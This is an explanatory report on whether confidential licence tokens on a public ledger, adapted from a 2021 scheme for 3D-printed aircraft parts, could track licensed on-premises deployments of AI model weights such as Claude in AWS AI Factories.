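# Confidential licence tokens for AI model weights: what a public ledger can and cannot prove

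## What a licence for model weights covers and what a ledger is asked to prove

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who holds them unencrypted can run and copy the model, so most developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, have kept the weights on their own machines or a cloud partner's and sold access over the internet. In a licensed deployment, the developer instead allows another party to run a copy at a named place and under stated limits. Somebody then has to track which copies exist, where they run and on what terms, and the parties do not all trust one another's records.

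A 2021 design for 3D-printed aircraft parts records manufacturing licences on a public ledger, which anyone can read and check and nobody can alter unnoticed. Each licence is a token, a ledger entry that gives its holder permission to make one part. Cryptography hides who holds the tokens, how many they hold and which part each token is for. In principle, the same design could license AI models, with one token for each permitted copy. How much the ledger would prove depends on what a weight licence permits and who wants to check it.

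### Claude in the customer's own building

In December 2026, licensed deployment of frontier models became a product that large organisations can order. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations expand* (2026) announced that customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud division, can for the first time run Anthropic's Claude models inside their own data centres. They do this through AWS AI Factories, a service that was then a year old. The customer supplies the building and power, and AWS installs and operates the processors, storage and networking. Each installation serves one customer, or a group that the customer chooses, such as the agencies of one government. AWS's product page offers OpenAI's models in the same way, with inference (running a trained model to produce answers) taking place entirely in the customer's data centre. The models available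 vary by country, according to Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026).

Amazon states that prompts and answers stay within the customer's security perimeter, that model providers have no access to customer content, and that nobody uses the content for training. The technical basis is Nitro v7, the newest version of AWS's isolation hardware, which Amazon describes as giving "Zero Operator Access". According to an AWS FAQ, this means that AWS staff and systems have no mechanism for logging in to the host machines or reading their memory.

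These are the vendors' own descriptions. KBY Technologies' *Claude On Premises* rightly notes that a claim in an announcement is not yet a contract term, and advises customers to ask how anyone audits the access restriction. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude on-premises*, looked for an independent audit and found none. The design may well work as AWS describes, but for now an outsider who believes so is relying on AWS's account.

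Although closed to inspection, each AI Factory remains connected to a parent AWS region, one of the company's ordinary cloud locations, through which customers manage it. Only AWS personnel may operate the infrastructure. Cornelißen notes that neither AWS nor Anthropic describes any way of running the system without a network. So AWS can presumably keep an inventory of machines and installed models, and perhaps a count of requests, without reading any prompts. KBY Technologies says customers should still ask AWS, among other things, which logs and telemetry leave the building. The answer matters for tracking because a licence might limit the number of requests.

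Adoption is still at an early stage. Amazon says the Turkish bank Akbank, the Brazilian legal software company Forlex and the energy company Petrobras are "looking to" bring Claude on-premises. Wheatley (2026) reported in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* that Akbank was already using it. Amazon's wording is safer to rely on because AWS says installation takes three to six months once a data centre is ready.

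### Who wants to see what

Five parties have a stake in the records of such a deployment: the developer, the host that operates the machines, the customer, the regulator and the public.

The developer's main concern is protecting the weights. Amazon says AWS meets Anthropic's security requirements, and Сизов (2026), in *AWS вперше робить Anthropic Claude доступним локально*, reports Amazon's statement that Nitro v7 was one reason Anthropic allowed local deployment at all. A developer therefore wants proof that each copy runs only on approved machines, that customers pay for what they use, and that nobody uses the model for something dangerous. It has little reason to publish how many copies it has licensed, to whom or at what price, because competitors would read the same ledger.

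Customers want nearly the reverse. They chose this product because their prompts and outputs must stay on their premises. On the AWS product page, Forlex's co-chief executive cites the confidentiality duties of Brazilian law firms. Even bare usage counts can reveal something, since a sudden jump in a law firm's use at two in the morning might tell a rival that a large transaction is under way. Customers also need to verify that the model answering their questions is the one they pay for and not a cheaper substitute. On misuse, developers and customers have begun to find a compromise. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes automated monitoring that sends its warnings to the customer with no human review at Anthropic. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports planned support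 for Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service through which AI Factories deliver Claude.

As the host, AWS has to satisfy Anthropic that the weights are safe and the bank that nobody reads its prompts. It would also rather keep its prices and infrastructure details private. AWS holds most of the evidence about its own conduct. For a related cloud service, Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* explains that authentication, audit logging and billing all run through AWS. A public ledger would therefore have to improve on competent private records kept by an interested party. AWS's product page and FAQ for AI Factories mention no ledger or tokens.

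A regulator wants to know who runs which model, where and at what scale, and to be able to reconstruct events after an incident. It can usually accept that the public sees none of this. But more than one government may have authority over a deployment. Cornelißen points out that AWS and Anthropic are American companies, subject to laws such as the CLOUD Act, which can give US authorities access to data that a US company controls. How far that law extends to an installation AWS says it cannot read is an open legal question. A Turkish bank might want records that its own supervisor can open but a foreign court cannot.

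The public has the least access. Journalists, researchers and rival governments see only announcements, and they have no standing to demand anyone's records. They might reasonably want to know whether the number of running copies of a dangerous model matches the number its developer admits to. Their lack of access is the best reason to make a ledger public, because a database that the host opens to the regulator already serves everybody else fairly well.

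### A permission that rests mostly on contract

An ordinary software licence relies on copyright. Copying the program without permission is unlawful, so the owner can pursue anybody who does it, including people who never agreed to the licence. Copyright may not protect weights. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, report that there is no settled precedent and that weights are less likely than source code to qualify, because copyright requires a human author. An automated training process sets the numbers in a weight file. They discuss open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for download, but the authorship problem applies equally to weights that a developer keeps secret.

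The developer's remaining protection is mainly contract, which binds only the people who agreed to it. A customer who runs two copies when the agreement allows one is in breach. A stranger who obtains a leaked copy has agreed to nothing, so the developer would have to rely on trade-secret or computer-crime law.

It is often unclear whether users of open-weight models have agreed to any limits on use. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on the public repository Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 425 carried an explicit licence, but only 106 had an acceptable use policy, a list of things the user may not do with the model. About 61% used permissive open-source licences such as Apache 2.0, which grant rights so broad that they leave no room for limits on use. Alibaba's Qwen models, almost a fifth of the sample, come under permissive licences, and their documentation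 does not refer to the separate usage policy. American courts have tended not to enforce hyperlinked terms when the user never had proper notice of them.

Holding a token on a ledger creates no duty unless a contract states what the ledger entry permits and the holder has accepted that contract. Closed deployments are better placed because the parties negotiate and sign a contract, and because the provider has practical ways to monitor use that publishers of open weights often lack.

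In the AWS case, the bank is apparently not the licensee of the weights. AWS says in its FAQ that customers can access the models without negotiating separate agreements with the model providers, so the permissions seem to run from developer to host and from host to customer. Cornelißen found no statement that a customer owns the weights or may take them away. The bank houses a copy of Claude but seems to have acquired only the right to send it requests. A token for that copy would more naturally belong to AWS, with a second instrument recording the bank's right to use it. Whoever held the token, it would not keep the model running if Anthropic withdrew the model or an export ban intervened. Cornelißen also points out this dependence.

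A full licence for model weights would need to state the model version, the site, the number of copies, the period, the permitted users, the forbidden uses, and whether the licensee may train the model further. Someone may later want to check any of these.

### Four claims in one question

Suppose a host holds a licence to run one copy of one model in a bank's data centre in Istanbul for a year, for the bank's own staff, at no more than a million requests a day. Asking whether everyone kept to the licence means asking about four separate claims:

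1. Licence: a valid licence exists, and nobody has used it twice.
2. Identity: the copy running in Istanbul is the licensed model.
3. Limits: use stayed within the agreed time, place, volume and purpose.
4. Completeness: no other copy exists, and no run took place outside the record.

A token system is well suited to proving the licence claim, because that claim concerns the ledger's own entries. A holder can copy a token as easily as any other file, but the ledger prevents double use by keeping a single agreed order of events. Once it records that the holder has spent the token, everyone rejects a second attempt. This proves that the developer's key issued the token, but not that the contract behind it is sound.

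To prove identity, some evidence has to connect the ledger entry to the file that the processors loaded. The token may name a particular model, but a dishonest operator could hold a token for a small model and run a large one, or charge customers for the large model and serve them the small one.

Some licence limits are easier to check than others. Checking the period needs a trustworthy clock, and checking the volume needs a meter that the operator cannot reset. Checking the purpose is much harder, because whether a request breaks a rule against, say, weapons research depends on its contents, which the bank bought the system to hide.

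Completeness is a different kind of claim from the rest because it means that no use went unrecorded. A record can be incomplete even if every line in it is true. If a thief copies the weights to an unregistered machine, that machine writes nothing to any ledger, and the token in Istanbul remains valid and properly used. Support for completeness has to come from outside the list of tokens, through control over the decryption keys, knowledge of where the suitable chips are, or some physical trace of computation.

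### The cryptographic and hardware tools

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short value of fixed length. With the common function SHA-256, the word "hello" gives a value beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" gives one beginning 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 value. The hash of a weight file, its weight digest, can therefore identify hundreds of gigabytes in 64 characters. It identifies only that exact file, since altering one number changes the digest completely, even if the model's answers stay the same.

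Hashing alone does not hide a number that is easy to guess. If a developer publishes the hash of the number of copies it has licensed, an outsider can hash 1, 2, 3 and so on until one matches. A commitment solves this by mixing in a random number. It is a short value that fixes the hidden data without revealing it, so nobody can change the data later. In a toy version of a scheme by the cryptographer Torben Pedersen, the commitment to a number v with random number r is the remainder when 2ᵛ × 3ʳ is divided by 23. For three licences and r = 2, the product is 72 and the commitment is 3. For four licences and r = 1, the product is 48 and the commitment is 2. Multiplying the two commitments gives 6, which is also the commitment to seven licences with r = 3. An auditor can use this property to confirm that hidden quantities add up to a stated total without learning any of them.

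In the toy example, the commitment 3 could also stand for zero licences with r = 1, since 2⁰ × 3¹ = 3. This ambiguity hides the number of licences, but with figures this small it also lets a cheat claim a different number later. Real systems depend on numbers so large that finding a second opening is infeasible.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. For example, a token holder can prove possession of a secret key without showing it, using a method that Claus Schnorr published in 1989. The arithmetic again uses remainders on division by 23, where the powers of 2 repeat after eleven steps. If the secret key is 7, the public key is 13, the remainder when 2⁷ is divided by 23.

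1. The holder picks a random number, 4, and sends 2⁴ = 16.
2. The checker replies with a random challenge, 3.
3. The holder answers with 4 + 3 × 7 = 25, which reduces to 3 because of the eleven-step cycle.
4. The checker computes 2³ = 8 and compares it with 16 × 13³, which also leaves 8.

Someone without the key can prepare for only one of the eleven possible challenges, and in a real system the odds of guessing right are negligible. The transcript reveals nothing about the key, because anyone could produce one without it by picking a challenge and an answer first and then working out an opening message to fit. More general proof systems extend the idea to any statement a computer can check, for instance that a hidden balance of tokens is not negative. They cannot establish that the input is true, so a proof about a commitment to "one copy" can be valid even if three copies are running.

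Connecting records to machines requires hardware support. A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that isolates code and data from the machine's owner and operator, who can switch it off but, if it works as intended, cannot look inside. Attestation is a signed statement by that hardware of which code and configuration it is running. For example, to check the machine in Istanbul, a developer sends it a fresh random number, 8301. The processor hashes the software it has loaded and signs the hash together with 8301, using a key that the chip maker has certified. The developer checks the signature, uses 8301 to confirm that the report is not a replay of an old one, and compares the hash with its list of approved software. The developer sends the key that decrypts the weights only if all three checks pass. The report covers only what the hardware measured. If the hardware measured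 only the serving software, that software must hash the weight file before the report can support the identity claim.

The same chip may both keep an operator out and prove to a third party what is running, but these are separate functions. Zero Operator Access, as Amazon describes it, keeps the operator out. A public ledger also needs proof of what is running, signed by someone other than the party under scrutiny. AWS makes the Trainium processors and the Nitro hardware in front of them, and it is also the host, so its signature would not be independent.

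## How confidential licence tokens work for 3D-printed parts

*Confidential Token-Based License Management* (Engelmann, Speichert et al., 2021) shows how to prove on a public ledger that a valid licence exists for an aircraft part and that nobody has used the licence twice, without revealing to competitors who bought what.

The paper's example is the belt mould, a plastic component of the flight attendant's seat in the Airbus A300 and A310. The original supplier is no longer available and the old tools are missing, so a 3D-printing company makes a replacement whenever an airline needs one. The designer, the printing company and the airline all want an accurate count of licences without relying on each other's records.

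### Why a readable ledger leaks business data

On Bitcoin or Ethereum, everyone can check a transaction because everyone can read it. If a printing company buys forty belt-mould licences in one week, rival printers learn that it has a large new order, and rival airlines may guess which fleet has trouble with its seats. Using account numbers instead of names gives little protection once somebody has linked a number to a firm. Engelmann and colleagues point out that companies usually cover such information with non-disclosure agreements, which publishing it on a transparent ledger would breach.

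Restricting the ledger to an industry consortium does not help much, because the competitors who would gain most from the data probably belong to the consortium. A separate ledger for each design fails too. *SwapCT* (Engelmann, Müller and colleagues, 2021) explains that traffic on such a ledger reveals business activity even if every entry is unreadable. All designs therefore have to share one ledger, and each entry has to hide which design it concerns.

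Earlier systems for licensing software on a blockchain did not go this far. Herbert and Litchfield proposed two schemes in *A Novel Method for Decentralised Peer-to-peer Software License Validation* (2015). According to Engelmann and colleagues, one added meaning to ordinary Bitcoin transactions and kept nothing confidential, while the other encrypted the licences but relied on an honest vendor to manage them. In *ReSOLV* (2018), Litchfield and Herbert presented a system that they describe as publicly auditable. They also observed that simpler proposals, which link a licence to a particular coin, prove ownership without validating the licence itself.

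### From SAMPL to a confidential design

The German researchers had themselves started with a transparent ledger. The software company PROSTEP led their project, SAMPL (Secure Additive Manufacturing Platform), from November 2016 to the end of 2019, with partners including the chip maker NXP. Ulm University, Engelmann's employer at the time, puts the federal funding at €2.6 million and gives safety as one motive, since an unauthorised printer might use inferior material. Fraunhofer ENAS's *SAMPL* describes the aim as securing the whole process, from the print data through printers with a built-in security chip to a finished part that can be matched to its print licence.

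*Intellectual Property Protection and Licensing of 3D Print with Blockchain Technology*, by Engelmann, Holland and colleagues, described the project's ledger in 2018. A smart contract on Ethereum, a program that the whole network runs and checks, stored each licence, such as Alice's permission for Bob to print four copies. The contract exchanged payment and licence in a single step, so neither side could take the other's property without handing over its own. A customer could also pass a licence to a printing company under a time lock. The company could not resell the licence, and if it went unused, it returned to the customer when the time ran out.

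The 2021 design drops programmable rules of this kind and has no equivalent of the time lock. Its users can only create and transfer tokens, which makes it easier to hide everything else about a transaction.

### Hiding the sender, recipient, type and amount

The licensing system can run on any ledger that supports many types of token and hides these four facts. Its authors chose SwapCT, a transaction system that three of them had helped design. SwapCT borrows heavily from the privacy-focused cryptocurrency Monero.

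SwapCT stores tokens in outputs, which behave rather like banknotes. A transaction uses up earlier outputs and creates new ones, including change for the payer. Each output contains an amount, a token type and an owner, all concealed.

To hide the recipient, the sender creates a new account for each payment by combining the recipient's long-term public key with a fresh random number. Two payments to the same company therefore go to two accounts that outsiders see as unrelated. The company uses its view key to find the payments and see the type and amount of tokens it received. It needs a separate spend key to move them.

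To hide the sender, the ledger shows each output being spent within a group of possible outputs, called an anonymity set or ring. A ring signature proves that the signer holds the key to one of them without revealing which. Because nobody else can tell which output was spent, the signer could try to spend it twice. To prevent this, the signer has to publish a tag calculated from the secret key of the real output. The same output always produces the same tag, and the network rejects any transaction whose tag it has already recorded.

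A ring protects less than its size suggests because spending patterns help an analyst rule out some of the decoys. Engelmann, Müller and colleagues estimate that Monero's default ring of 11 may leave only 4 to 6 plausible sources in the worst case, and that a ring of 123 would leave 40 to 60. The licensing prototype used a ring of 27, which would leave roughly 9 to 15 at the same proportions.

Commitments hide the token type and the amount. Each transaction also carries a zero-knowledge proof that it obeys the conservation rule:

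For every token type, the sum of the input amounts = the sum of the output amounts.

The rule has to hold for each type separately. Otherwise a printing company could turn licences for a cheap bracket into licences for an engine part.

### From a design file to a tradable licence

The designer starts by hashing the design file together with a label:

F = H('design' || file)

H is the hash function and || joins two pieces of data. The result, F, is the token type for this design, and the label distinguishes it from other kinds of token. The designer registers F on the ledger and receives the entire supply at once. Nobody can issue more tokens of this type later, so Engelmann and colleagues suggest an initial supply of 2⁶⁴ − 1, about 18 billion billion, for ordinary parts, though a designer who wants scarcity can issue 100 instead.

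The network checks that nobody has already registered F, the hash of the design file. Registration makes F public, but not the designer's identity or the size of the supply. Anyone who has the file can hash it to see whether it is registered, while everyone else sees a meaningless number. A buyer who hears that only 100 licences exist must either trust the designer or ask the designer to open the commitment. Even then, the limit applies only to that exact file, because the designer can make a trivial change to the design and register the new hash with a new supply.

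The designer sells tokens through an atomic swap, in which both transfers happen or neither does. Suppose five licences cost €500 and the ledger also carries tokens that represent euros. The designer signs an offer to give five licence tokens in exchange for 500 euro tokens, and the printing company signs the matching offer. Either party or an outsider can then merge the two offers into one transaction, without learning any secret keys or being able to redirect the tokens. The public can't distinguish the result from an ordinary transfer.

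Whoever merges the offers sees the types and amounts, though not the parties, and must delete these details before publishing the transaction. SwapCT needs several independent mergers because a single exchange that handled all the offers could partly reconstruct who was trading with whom.

Tokens can pass through resellers on the way to a printing company. All tokens of a type are interchangeable, and tracing a token back to the designer requires the cooperation of every previous owner. The designer also cannot track a licence after selling it. It knows which one-time account it sent the token to, but it cannot tell when the buyer spends from that account or on what.

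### Binding the licence to a part

A printing company that holds a token downloads the design file, hashes it with the same label and compares the result with F. A match shows that the file is the licensed one. The company then prints the part and gives it an electronic identifier, such as a random number of at least 96 bits in an embedded radio-frequency (RFID) tag. Earlier work had shown that an industrial printer can build such a tag into the belt mould.

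Each part has its own ledger account, derived from its identifier, that can only receive tokens. The owner of an ordinary account chooses a secret spend key and calculates the public key from it. For a part, the software derives the public spend key directly from the identifier, so nobody has the matching secret key, and calculating it is infeasible. The software also derives the part's secret view key from the identifier, then calculates the public view key from that secret.

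The printing company then sends one token of type F to the part's account, where it stays permanently, so the company cannot take it back and use it for a second part. Anyone who can read the tag can derive the view key, search the ledger and find the licence.

A part can receive more tokens later in its life. A testing firm can create a token type from the text "Quality Assured by A. Inc." and send one token to each part that passes inspection, or send one to five tokens as a grade. Because the ledger records the time of every transfer, the part's account becomes a service history. Anyone could register a text containing another firm's name, so Engelmann and colleagues suggest that a regulator such as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency could sign the genuine types.

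Nobody can remove an approval from a receive-only account, but a firm can cancel it by adding a revocation token. If thieves steal its stock, for example, the firm can send a revocation token to each part's account, and buyers then treat those parts as invalid. A saboteur could also send false revocations to keep sound parts out of use, so whoever checks a part has to confirm that the revocation is genuine.

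Some tokens are meant to be transferred, such as a reward for each part a worker processes. These go to a second account whose spend key also comes from the identifier, so anyone who reads the tag can collect them. For sensitive parts, the owner can mix a secret into the view key and prove selected facts to a chosen checker. Companies can also deposit escrow keys for the authorities.

### Registering one belt mould

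Suppose the printing company holds five belt-mould licence tokens in a single output and has just printed one part. Its transaction uses up that output and creates two new ones, one with a single token for the part's account and one with the remaining four tokens as change for the company.

The toy arithmetic used earlier for Pedersen commitments shows how the network can check this without seeing the amounts. The commitment to a number v with random number r was the remainder when 2ᵛ × 3ʳ is divided by 23. Now let 2 stand for the belt-mould design, so that a different design would have a different base. The company picks the random numbers 7, 5 and 2 and obtains three commitments:

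- Input, five licences: 2⁵ × 3⁷ leaves 18.
- Output to the part, one licence: 2¹ × 3⁵ leaves 3.
- Change, four licences: 2⁴ × 3² leaves 6.

The two outputs multiply to 18, the same as the input, because 1 + 4 = 5 and 5 + 2 = 7. In the real system the random numbers don't have to add up, and the company instead proves that it knows the difference.

Another value hides the design itself. The company multiplies the base by a random power of 3, which gives 2 × 3¹ = 6 for the input and 2 × 3² = 18 for the part, so the second value is three times the first. With numbers of realistic size, the company could prove that it knows which power of 3 equals this ratio only if both values hid the same design.

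Multiplication alone would let a cheat turn five licences into outputs of nine and minus four, which also add up to five. Each output therefore comes with a proof that its amount lies between 0 and 2⁶⁴ − 1. The company also makes a fresh commitment for the input, because reusing the original would show which ring member it is spending. The ring signature proves that the fresh commitment contains the same type and amount as the real input.

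With a ring of 27, the people involved can learn the following:

| Fact | Anyone reading the ledger | Printing company | Holder of the part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | One of 27 possible sources | Itself | One of 27 possible sources |
| Recipient | Two accounts with no visible owners | The part and itself | This part; the other account stays unidentified |
| Design | Hidden | Belt mould | Belt mould, after comparing the token type with F |
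| Amount | Hidden, but inputs equal outputs | Five in, one and four out | One received; the change stays hidden |
| Time | Visible | Visible | Visible |

The designer, who is not a party to this transaction, learns no more from it than the public does. The part's holder can confirm that a licence exists but cannot tell from the licence token who printed the part. A quality token with a published type can show who did.

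### Speed, storage and search

Engelmann and colleagues timed a prototype on transactions with two inputs and two outputs, which they expect to be the most common. A server with 64 processor threads verified a median of 591 transactions a second, and 582 in the worst case. To imitate the modest electronics inside a printer, they created transactions on a first-generation Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. Creating a typical transaction, with few inputs and outputs, took less than a minute, which is very little compared with the time needed to print a part.

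One server could handle the transactions for an aircraft manufacturer. A company like Airbus builds about 800 aircraft a year, and at 350,000 parts per aircraft this comes to about nine transactions a second. A higher estimate of six million parts per aircraft would raise the rate to about 150 a second. Car manufacturing would require far more capacity, since 97 million vehicles a year with up to 15,000 parts each would produce up to about 46,000 transactions a second.

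The paper estimates that at 50,000 transactions a second, each participant would need around 100 servers to verify everything and one more to watch for new outputs. At about 5 kB per transaction, the ledger would grow by 20 TB a day. These estimates agree with the measurements, but few parts suppliers would run 100 servers to check a public ledger. The paper suggests that smaller firms could rely on a larger company's verified copy, but they would then partly depend on other people's records again. The prototype did not test how a network would agree on the order of so many transactions, and the paper assumes that an efficient consensus method can do it.

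Finding a part's tokens takes longer as the ledger grows. Nothing visible in an output shows which part it belongs to, so the software has to test the outputs one by one with the part's view key. The server tested a median of 260,000 outputs a second. If one aircraft maker recorded nine transactions a second, with two outputs each, searching a year of its records would take a little over half an hour. If the ledger recorded 50,000 transactions a second, searching a year of records would take about 140 days. A known production date would shorten the search for the original licence, but not the search for a revocation, which could have arrived at any time since.

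### Where the proof stops

The security analysis assumes that every participant may try to cheat within the ledger but will report honestly about the physical world. A printing company with one licence could print ten belt moulds and register only one. The ledger would have no record of the other nine, and somebody would have to inspect them to notice that they have no licence token. The company could also attach a valid token to a badly made part.

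A counterfeiter can also copy the number from a simple RFID tag to a second part. Both parts then lead to the same account and appear to be licensed. A smart card that answers cryptographic challenges is much harder to copy but costs orders of magnitude more.

Engelmann and colleagues argue that a permanent record encourages honesty because people can be held to account later. This argument is only partly convincing, because the ledger hides who sent each token and investigators would first need somebody to open the relevant records. An unregistered part also has no record on the ledger.

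The token type identifies an exact file rather than the shape it describes, so a thief who moves one point in the design by a distance too small to see can register the altered file as an original. Software can compare shapes, but the available methods use approximate rules that a deliberate cheat can get around. Engelmann, Holland and colleagues note that metal printing also often requires legitimate adjustments to the model that no smart contract can interpret, so the printing company's quality manager has to confirm that the part was made correctly.

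The identifier is a weak point for confidentiality, because anyone who has read it can store it and follow the part's account indefinitely, including every later inspection, repair or revocation. A former owner or a mechanic could do this years after handling the part. The random 96-bit number protects only against strangers, who could otherwise open one account after another by guessing consecutive serial numbers.

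### Use and development since 2021

No manufacturer is publicly known to have adopted the confidential system. PROSTEP's *Great interest in blockchain and 3D printing* (2019) declared the SAMPL technology suitable for practical use, citing reports from users, but this was the vendor's own judgement, made two years before the confidential design. The SwapCT researchers considered their protocol ready for production after an audit of the implementation, but the code they released is an insecure prototype for reproducing the timings.

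*Zswap* (Engelmann, Kerber and colleagues, 2022) extends the underlying transaction method by moving SwapCT's exchanges to the kind of proof used by Zcash, another private cryptocurrency. This lets a spent output hide among all the outputs on the ledger instead of a small ring. Unfinished offers also reveal less, because whoever merges them sees only the total that each side wants to give and receive.

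Midnight's *Zswap* describes a variant of this method in a working blockchain. In March, The Block's *Cardano's Charles Hoskinson unveils privacy-preserving Midnight partner chain* (2026) reported that named companies, including Google Cloud and MoneyGram, would run the network at first. Midnight says its main network had moved to version 9 of its ledger software by late 2026.

Midnight derives a token type by hashing a contract's address with a user-supplied value, which could be the hash of a design file. But its Zswap documentation describes no receive-only accounts for physical objects and warns that details of the currency system may still change. A developer would have to build the licensing system on top of Midnight.

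*Optimistic Verifiable Claims* (Corn, Rožman and Podržaj, 2026) takes a different approach to confidential manufacturing. It addresses the problem that a printing company cannot price a job without seeing the design, but the customer does not want to show it. The customer posts an encrypted design, a hash of the file and a claim about the design, such as how much material it will use. The claim stands unless the chosen printing company challenges it. If it does, the customer must either reveal the design publicly so that a smart contract can check the claim, or give up the deal.

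For a 6.41 MB test file, an undisputed job cost $7,207 on Ethereum and $2.87 on opBNB, while a fully contested job cost $49,660 on Ethereum and $19.73 on opBNB. Unlike a licence token, this approach can test a claim about what the file contains, but a competitor willing to start a dispute can force the customer to choose between keeping the file secret and keeping the contract. Corn and colleagues leave to future work a version that uses zero-knowledge proofs to settle disputes without disclosure.

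## What changes when the licensed object is a file of model weights

In the parts system, every licence ends up attached to a physical thing. A belt mould carries one tag and has one account, and an inspector with doubts can examine it. A running copy of a model is a set of numbers in processor memory. It disappears when the power goes off, and anyone who can read it can copy it.

Much of the accounting still works, because a token can represent permission to run a copy of the model just as well as permission to print a part. Problems arise where the parts system relies on the part being a physical object.

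| Parts system | Model weights | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Design file, identified by its hash | Weight file, identified by its weight digest | Partly. The digest identifies the file, but the file is already the finished product. |
| Licence token for one part | Licence token for one running copy | Yes, for counting and for preventing double use. It also needs an end date and a definition of "one copy". |
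| Printed part | Running copy | No. Copying takes minutes and leaves no object to inspect. |
| Identifier embedded in the part | Key built into the hardware | Only if a separate secret protects the account. |
| Quality token | Evaluation result | Yes, for the exact file that the evaluator tested. |
| Repair recorded in the part's account | Fine-tuning or quantising | No. A repaired part keeps its identity, while an altered file gets a new digest. |
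| Revocation token | Withdrawn licence | Only as a record. The machine can keep running. |

Evaluation results fit a ledger better than quality tokens do. An inspector has to test each belt mould because any print can fail, but exact copies of a weight file all contain the same numbers. An evaluator can therefore test the model once and attach the result to the digest. The result covers only the set-up the evaluator ran, because the same weights may behave differently with other standing instructions or without safety filters.

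### A second copy costs almost nothing

Decrypted weights are much easier to duplicate than printed parts. A printing company with one licence can cheat by printing ten belt moulds, but each extra mould takes material and machine time and ends up in an aircraft, where somebody may read its tag. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte, which a 10-gigabit network link can move in about 13 minutes.

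A licence token can limit copying only if the weights stay encrypted outside approved hardware. Finding copies that have already leaked requires evidence from outside the ledger.

The licence also has to define what counts as a copy. Operators usually spread a frontier model across many processors, and a busy site may load it several times to serve more users. A bank with one token and eight identical servers could reasonably claim to be running one copy or eight. Licensing by site avoids this argument, but it sets no limit on how much each site runs.

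### Fine-tuning and quantising change the digest

Customers often alter the models they license. Google (2025) describes a typical supply chain in which one team trains a large foundation model and a separate team, perhaps at another company, fine-tunes it by training it further for a particular task. A customer may also quantise the model, storing each number less precisely to save memory. Going from 16 bits per number to 4 shrinks the file to about a quarter of its size. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) notes that quantising changes the parameter values but preserves what the model does.

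Changing the weights file produces a new digest, so the altered model no longer matches its licence type. A site that makes such a change in good faith still holds a valid token, but for a file it no longer runs. The same property helps a site with a stolen file, which can change a single number in it and truthfully say that its digest matches no licensed model.

Even the digest of an unaltered model needs a careful definition, because a model usually consists of several files. A signing format from OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source software security, lists the hash of every file in the bundle, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units a model processes. The developer signs the whole list. A licence type based on that list would cover all of these files, but it would not cover an adapter, a small add-on file that changes a model's behaviour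 without altering the original weights, unless the machine also reported which adapters it had loaded.

Some similarity tests can recognise an altered model. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* compared several of them on models that had been fine-tuned, pruned (stripped of some parameters), quantised or merged with other models. Its own method gave fine-tuned models similarity scores close to 1, the maximum, while scores from two parameter-based methods dropped clearly for some of them. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) instead checks whether changes in a model's knowledge and parameters are consistent with descent from the claimed parent.

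These tests provide useful evidence in a dispute. *modelDNA* (2026) describes the case of Reflection-70B, which was marketed in September 2024 as a breakthrough fine-tune. Members of the public then compared its weights with those of other models and found that the claims did not hold up. *modelDNA* needs to read only about 100 to 300 MB of a model with 7 billion parameters.

A similarity score depends on a threshold, and a wrong threshold can produce a false accusation, which *modelDNA* treats as worse than a missed match. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) found that independently trained models can share a pattern that looks like a sign of common descent, so its method has to separate the shared part of the pattern from the part specific to one model. A similarity test also requires access to the weights, which ledger members don't have if they see only commitments. The members must also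 all agree on a yes or no answer.

The practical solution is for the developer to register each derived model as a new type and record its parent. Whoever registers a type receives its entire supply, so a customer that registered its own fine-tuned version could issue itself as many licences as it liked.

### What a registered digest gives away

Engelmann and colleagues' scheme publishes every token type at registration, so anyone with a leaked weight file could hash it and find the matching entry. The match shows that the file is an exact copy of the registered one and when the registration happened. This is useful to a buyer of stolen weights who has no reason to trust the seller. If the developer also publishes a signed list of file hashes, people who have never held the file can find the entry too.

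A salt, a random number mixed into the hash, prevents this:

F = H('model' || digest || s)

Here s is the salt and F is the published type. A thief can calculate the digest but would have to guess s, which is infeasible if s is 256 random bits. The developer gives s privately to each customer, who hashes the file, adds the salt and compares the result with F. A customer can leak the salt, so a cautious developer might use a different one for each customer, though this requires more registrations.

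Using a salt weakens the public check. The network still rejects a second registration of the same F, but it can't detect when two different values of F come from the same file. A developer who has promised to issue only 100 licences can choose a new salt and register the same weights again with another 100 licences. A thief can also register a stolen file under a different salt.

This loss is smaller than it looks, because a trivial change to the file already gets past the original check. Salting matters more to outsiders who obtained the weights legitimately, such as researchers working with an open-weight model. They could check an unsalted entry themselves but would need the developer's help to check a salted one.

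A developer could recover part of the check by computing every type from the file's digest and a single secret key that it had publicly committed to in advance. It would attach a zero-knowledge proof that it had done so. The same file would always give the same type, so the network could reject repeats, but nobody without the key could test a leaked file. The proof should take little computation because it would cover a 32-byte digest instead of the whole weight file. The method would restrain only developers who had committed to a single key, and it would not catch slightly altered files.

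### A machine's public key cannot protect its account

The tag in a belt mould carries a number that identifies the part, and software derives the account's view key from the same number. This is tolerable because somebody has to get close to the part to read the tag.

A server has to identify itself to strangers over a network. Clients that check its attestation may receive the chip's public key or a certificate containing it. If the site's view key were derived from that public key, every such client could read the site's licences, renewals and withdrawals for as long as the ledger existed. The chip maker could do the same for every machine whose key it had certified. Any such client could also take the site's transferable tokens, because the parts system derives their spend key from the identifier as well.

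The two jobs therefore need separate values. The hardware key can stay public and sign attestations, while the account depends on a random secret that the site keeps private. The machine signs a statement linking itself to the account, and the site shows that statement only to people who need it.

The option that Engelmann and colleagues offer for sensitive parts already mixes a secret into the view key. It also lets the owner prove a licence to one chosen checker, by proving that at least one of two statements is true:

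- This account received this licence.
- I know the checker's secret key.

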